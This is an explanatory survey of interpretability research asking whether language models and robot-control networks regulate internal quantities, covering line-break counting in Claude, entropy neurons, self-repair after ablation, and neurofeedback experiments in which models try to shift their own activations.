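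Even a perfect action-conditioned probe would not show that the network itself predicts the consequences of its actions. In the driving example, the network supplies only the present position and speed, and the probe contains the formula for what the steering will do. To show that the network makes the prediction, a researcher would have to find the predicted outcome in the activations before the robot moves, then change it to see whether the robot chooses a different movement.

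Jeong and colleagues also define a successful edit: moving the activations further along a chosen direction should never move the expected future value the wrong way. In their formulation, the model produces a short series of actions and carries it out without receiving a new image. The effect of an edit within that series is therefore open-loop, and the model may start to undo it once it receives its next image.

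*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) edits a network's activations to counter image noise, changes to the camera and changes to the gripper's position. It constructs directions in activation space by contrasting desirable activations with undesirable ones, then uses a method from control engineering to steer the activations. A direction that separates normal images from noisy ones shows that noise affects the network, but not that the network uses an internal state as an estimate of the noise. Steering could help the robot even without such an estimate, by moving the activations back towards their normal range.

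## What has been found in language models?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, making one *forward pass* for each. The text so far enters at the first layer, each layer updates the activations in turn, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. A higher layer can offset what a lower layer did, but it can't change what the lower layer computed. Later passes can use activations from earlier passes, but this also carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from a higher layer can get back to the first layer only through the token that the model writes.

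A feedback loop in a language model has to run through text. The model reads its own earlier words, or a reply to them from a user or software tool. If a researcher edits the activations, later layers may counter the edit within the same pass. Their response doesn't change the input they received, so there is no feedback loop, even though the effect can look like regulation.

Regulating a quantity also takes more than computing it. Suppose a user asks for an answer of 200 words, and someone inserts 50 extra words halfway through. A model that regulates the length will shorten the rest of the answer, while one that planned five points of 40 words each will end up with 250. Most experiments on language models examine how the model predicts the next token of a fixed text. They can show that a model computes something it could use for regulation, but they seldom show that it does so.

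### Counting characters to the end of a line

Emails, court rulings and computer code often have a maximum line width. A model continuing such a text must start a new line when the next word won't fit, but it receives each token as a number that doesn't indicate the token's length in characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

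A linear probe on an early layer recovered the number of characters since the last line break with an *R²* of 0.985. However, when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among them. They had first tried to understand the mechanism using only probes and patching and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the position in the line and the line width.

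The curve helps the model compare the count with the width. It makes this comparison with *attention heads*, components that match the current token against earlier ones and copy information from those that match best. As a simplified example, suppose the model encodes numbers as directions on a circle, with 3 degrees for each character. A count of *i* then points at an angle of 3*i* degrees, and a width of *k* at 3*k* degrees. If a head turns the count by a further 15 degrees, the match between the two directions is

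*cos(3° × (k − i − 5))*

This value is highest when exactly five characters remain, regardless of the line's width. It is 1 for 45 characters out of 50 and for 95 out of 100, but only 0.26 for 20 out of 50. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising past the limit without a peak.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that work much like this. Before a head turns the counts, the similarity between a count and the matching width is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A single head can't distinguish every distance. In the example, the match is 0.97 both when no characters remain and when ten do. A second head that turns the count by 45 degrees gives 0.71 when no characters remain and 0.97 when ten do. Claude has several such heads with different offsets,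 and their combined output shows how many characters remain. The model then compares this number with the length of the word it is about to write.

Interventions supported this account. Removing the directions that encode the count hurt the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next. In a more precise test, the line had reached 42 characters with a limit of 50, and the next word needed 10, so the model should have broken the line. Within the six dimensions, the researchers replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for another count, which was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

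The researchers also disrupted the count by inserting the characters "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length. These characters mark positions in records of changes to computer code, where it might make sense to start the count from them. Attention heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the next break reliably. This resembles misrepresentation, but the disrupted count may not have a definite wrong value. If "@@" restarts the count, the model should break the line one full width after it.

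In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve, close to a helix, in the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's three main directions made the model much worse at breaking lines, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. They then trained one copy of the model to predict line breaks and another only to make its count fit an ideal helix.

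| Version of the model | Average error in characters | Fit to the helix (*R²*) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained to predict line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only to fit the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

The version with the neatest count was not the best at breaking lines. Copying the helix part of the activations from either trained version into the original reduced its error only to 12.9, possibly because many of the original model's errors come from misjudging the line width, not the count. Its average error was 32.9 characters when it had seen only one to three earlier lines, and an accurate count helps little before the model knows the width. Todd and colleagues conclude that training on the helix also improved something outside the part they targeted.

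### Is line length a regulated variable?

When a model writes wrapped text itself, its line length could be a regulated variable. The character count rises with each word until the model starts a new line, much as a room warms until the thermostat switches the heater off. But both studies used prepared text, so they tested how the model decides to start a new line without testing the feedback loop in which its own output changes the count. An experimenter could test that loop by inserting extra characters into the model's lines as it writes. If the model regulates line length, it should start each new line correspondingly sooner.

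The reference value would also be part of the loop, because the model has to infer the line width from earlier lines, including any it wrote. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether it uses the longest line or some running average. Most lines end a few characters short of the limit because the next word doesn't fit. A model that used the longest line would therefore keep to the same width, while one that used an average would keep lowering its limit as it wrote, and its paragraphs would gradually narrow.

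The swaps are good evidence that Claude uses the count as a count, but it is less clear that Claude stores one, because the counting heads attend to the earlier part of the line again at every token. In effect, they estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply by an average length of about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. The count contains information that is not in the latest token, but all of it is in the text as a whole, so the question, as Sion notes, is how the model organises and uses that information.

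Recurrent networks, an older design, can't look back at the text, so they had to store such a count and carry it forward. Barez and colleagues recall that Karpathy and colleagues (2015) found neurons tracking line length in these networks. In Claude, the line width is a better candidate for a stored estimate than the count, because the model works out the width at the line breaks and retrieves it at later tokens.

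Editing the count at a single token could show whether Claude also carries it forward. If the model recalculates the count at each token, the error should disappear at the next one. If it updates the previous count, the error should last until the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues changed the last two tokens before the decision, so their experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

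### Neurons that lower confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last layer that adjust a model's confidence in its next token. Some are *entropy neurons*, which earlier researchers named for their effect on the entropy of the output. They change how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens, with little effect on which token is most likely.

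After the last layer, *layer normalisation* rescales the activation to a standard size. A matrix then turns the activation into a score for each token, and each token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score. Entropy neurons write in directions that the matrix maps almost to zero, so they make the activation larger with almost no direct effect on the scores. Normalisation then shrinks the whole activation, including the part that determines the scores.

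For example, suppose the part that determines the scores has a length of 1, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular part with a length of 1.73. The total length is √(1² + 1.73²), or about 2, so normalisation halves the scores. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens become 2, 1 and 0. The tokens stay in the same order, but their probabilities change from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits.

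To test this mechanism in the small model GPT-2, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activity, once with normalisation working as usual and once with its scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a substantial difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect of fixing them. The researchers found similar neurons in several other models with up to 7 billion parameters.

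The researchers also gave GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model's confidence rises sharply during the repeat because it can copy the earlier text. One entropy neuron became more active and partly counteracted this rise. When the researchers kept the neuron from exceeding its average activity during the first reading, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70 percent. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activity close to its earlier level.

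These results don't show that the neuron represents confidence. Its activity affects the output only through the final rescaling, so it adjusts confidence directly rather than supplying an estimate for other components to use. Nothing in the forward pass measures the resulting entropy and compares it with a target. The neuron is closer to the kind of regulator Conant and Ashby recommended, which responds to the cause of a disturbance rather than to the resulting error. Repetition tends to make the model very confident, and the neuron responds to the repetition before the confidence reaches the output. Feedback did play a part during training, when mistakes that increased the loss led to changes in the weights. On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

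An earlier layer might still contain an estimate of confidence that drives the neuron, but Stolfo and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the driving signal instead indicates that repetition has occurred. A researcher could test this by making the model more confident without any repetition, for instance by editing the activations before the last layer to favour the leading token. The neuron should become more active if it responds to confidence, but not if it responds only to repetition. Until someone runs this test, the evidence favours simple scaling over a stored estimate.

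### When later layers make up for a missing part

When researchers remove a component from a language model, later layers sometimes offset part of the effect. Researchers call this *self-repair*. Some apparent repair can come from normalisation alone, so the effect need not mean that the model detects the damage and corrects it.

Suppose two attention heads each contribute 2 to the part of the activation that favours the right answer, and the rest of the activation is perpendicular to this part and has length 3. The total length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so after normalisation the score for the right answer is 4/5, or 0.80. If we remove one head, the length becomes √(2² + 3²) = 3.61, and the score is 2/3.61, or 0.55. If the activation were still divided by 5, the score would be 0.40. Normalisation therefore recovers almost two fifths of the loss, although no part of the network detects that a head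 is missing.

Redundancy is another possibility. A later head may be able to find the same answer in the text, and contribute it only when the activation doesn't already favour an answer. Or a later layer may measure how strongly the activation favours the answer and add whatever is lacking. This would be a kind of error correction, but not feedback, because the layer can't measure the result and adjust again.

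Strengthening a component would distinguish these explanations better than removing it. If we doubled the first head's contribution, a layer that corrects errors should lower the score again, and by more when the excess is larger, while a backup that only replaces missing contributions would not respond. Freezing the normalisation scale, as Stolfo and colleagues did, would keep the rescaling from being mistaken for a correction. Without such a test, a partial recovery after removal is weak evidence that the model stores an estimate of what its output should be.

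### Models asked to change their own activations

In *neurofeedback*, people watch a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to Llama and Qwen models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They gave a model up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. The label depended on where the model's activations for that sentence fell along a chosen direction, such as one that separates moral from immoral sentences.

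The models learned to predict the labels of new sentences, most easily for the moral direction. Reporting a state in this way is different from regulating it. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that changing a model's internal belief state also changes its report of that state. The report would then depend on the state, but that doesn't mean the model uses the report to keep the state at a particular level.

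Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to imitate one of the labels. When the models wrote their own sentences, their activations moved clearly in the requested direction. The effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence. This smaller effect grew through the layers and then fell sharply at the last one. Ji-An and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the last layer actively erases the effect, but that layer may just be dropping whatever isn't relevant to predicting the next token.

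*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) objects that a model can succeed without access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are about kindness, the model can write another sentence about kindness, which will produce matching activations. Even when the researchers supply the sentence, the activations may reflect the sentence about kindness that the model was planning to write.

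In their own experiment, the model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it received a score calculated from its activations, which it was supposed to maximise without knowing what the score measured. This created a feedback loop, because the model read each score before its next attempt. Some sessions rewarded one end of the scale, some rewarded the other, and some gave random scores. In the main sentiment results, the probe's reading rose over the turns in all three conditions. Across four models and three datasets, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction, but every effect was small (less than half a standard deviation for the probe readings).

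More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment data. A high score is itself good news, so reading one might make the model's activations more positive even if the model is not controlling them. Giving the model equally high scores for negative activations would test this.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, separated a model's internal control of its activations from the effect of writing suitable text. One model wrote sentences, which were scored by the activations they produced when either that model or another one read them. The study used 42 measures of the activations, most of them chosen to be hard to guess from the text. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, compared with sessions that displayed random scores.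 But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model was significantly better at moving its own scores than other models'.

This favours coupling through the text. The writer tries a sentence, reads the score and adjusts the next sentence. It doesn't need an internal estimate of the activations it is changing, and it has no access to them when they belong to another model. The conversation records which sentences worked.

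The researchers then kept the sentence fixed, as Aoki and colleagues had done, and told ten models either to raise or to lower the score. After 30 turns, the two instructions had produced different scores in three models. The gap was widest in Qwen3.5-27B, at 1.8 points, while Qwen3.6-27B had a gap of 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B one of only 0.4. For the other seven models, the gap was no more than 0.2 points in either direction. The three models apparently change how they process a sentence in response to the scores, but only slightly. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that the random scores they used for comparison have different effects under the two instructions.

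No model in these experiments was told to hold its activations steady. To test regulation, researchers could tell a model to keep the displayed score at 50 while secretly adding 10 to every score. A model that regulates the displayed score would bring the true score down to 40. The researchers could then hide the score, change the surrounding text, and see whether the model still corrected its activations. Success with the score visible would show only that the model and display together regulate it, but continued correction with the score hidden would be evidence that the model has an internal estimate. When the sentence is held constant, the effects found so far are much too small to cancel an offset of 10.

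### Do models resist unwanted changes?

Baldelli and colleagues describe two further studies of changes that a model might counter. In one, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a named concept. In almost every model, the concept was more detectable in the activations when the model was asked to think about it. When the models were asked not to think about it, the concept was only as detectable as when it was not mentioned at all.

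This could be regulation towards a normal level, or the instruction might cancel the effect of mentioning the concept. To tell the two apart, a researcher could add the concept's direction to the activations while the model copies the sentence. If the model regulates the concept's strength, it should counter the addition, and counter larger additions more. If the instruction only cancels the mention, the addition should remain. Adding random directions of the same size would show whether the response is specific to the concept.

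McKenzie and colleagues (2026) studied whether models notice steering and recover from it. A model could recover just by responding to the text it has already written. For example, if a researcher steers a model towards writing about the sea when the user has asked about tax, the model might write a sentence about boats, read it, and return to tax, even if no internal state registers the steering. To test this, a researcher could keep the steering on but replace each sentence about boats with what the unsteered model would have written. If the model still counters the steering, something in its activations must be responding to the steering itself. If it no longer does, its recovery depended on reading the off-topic sentences.
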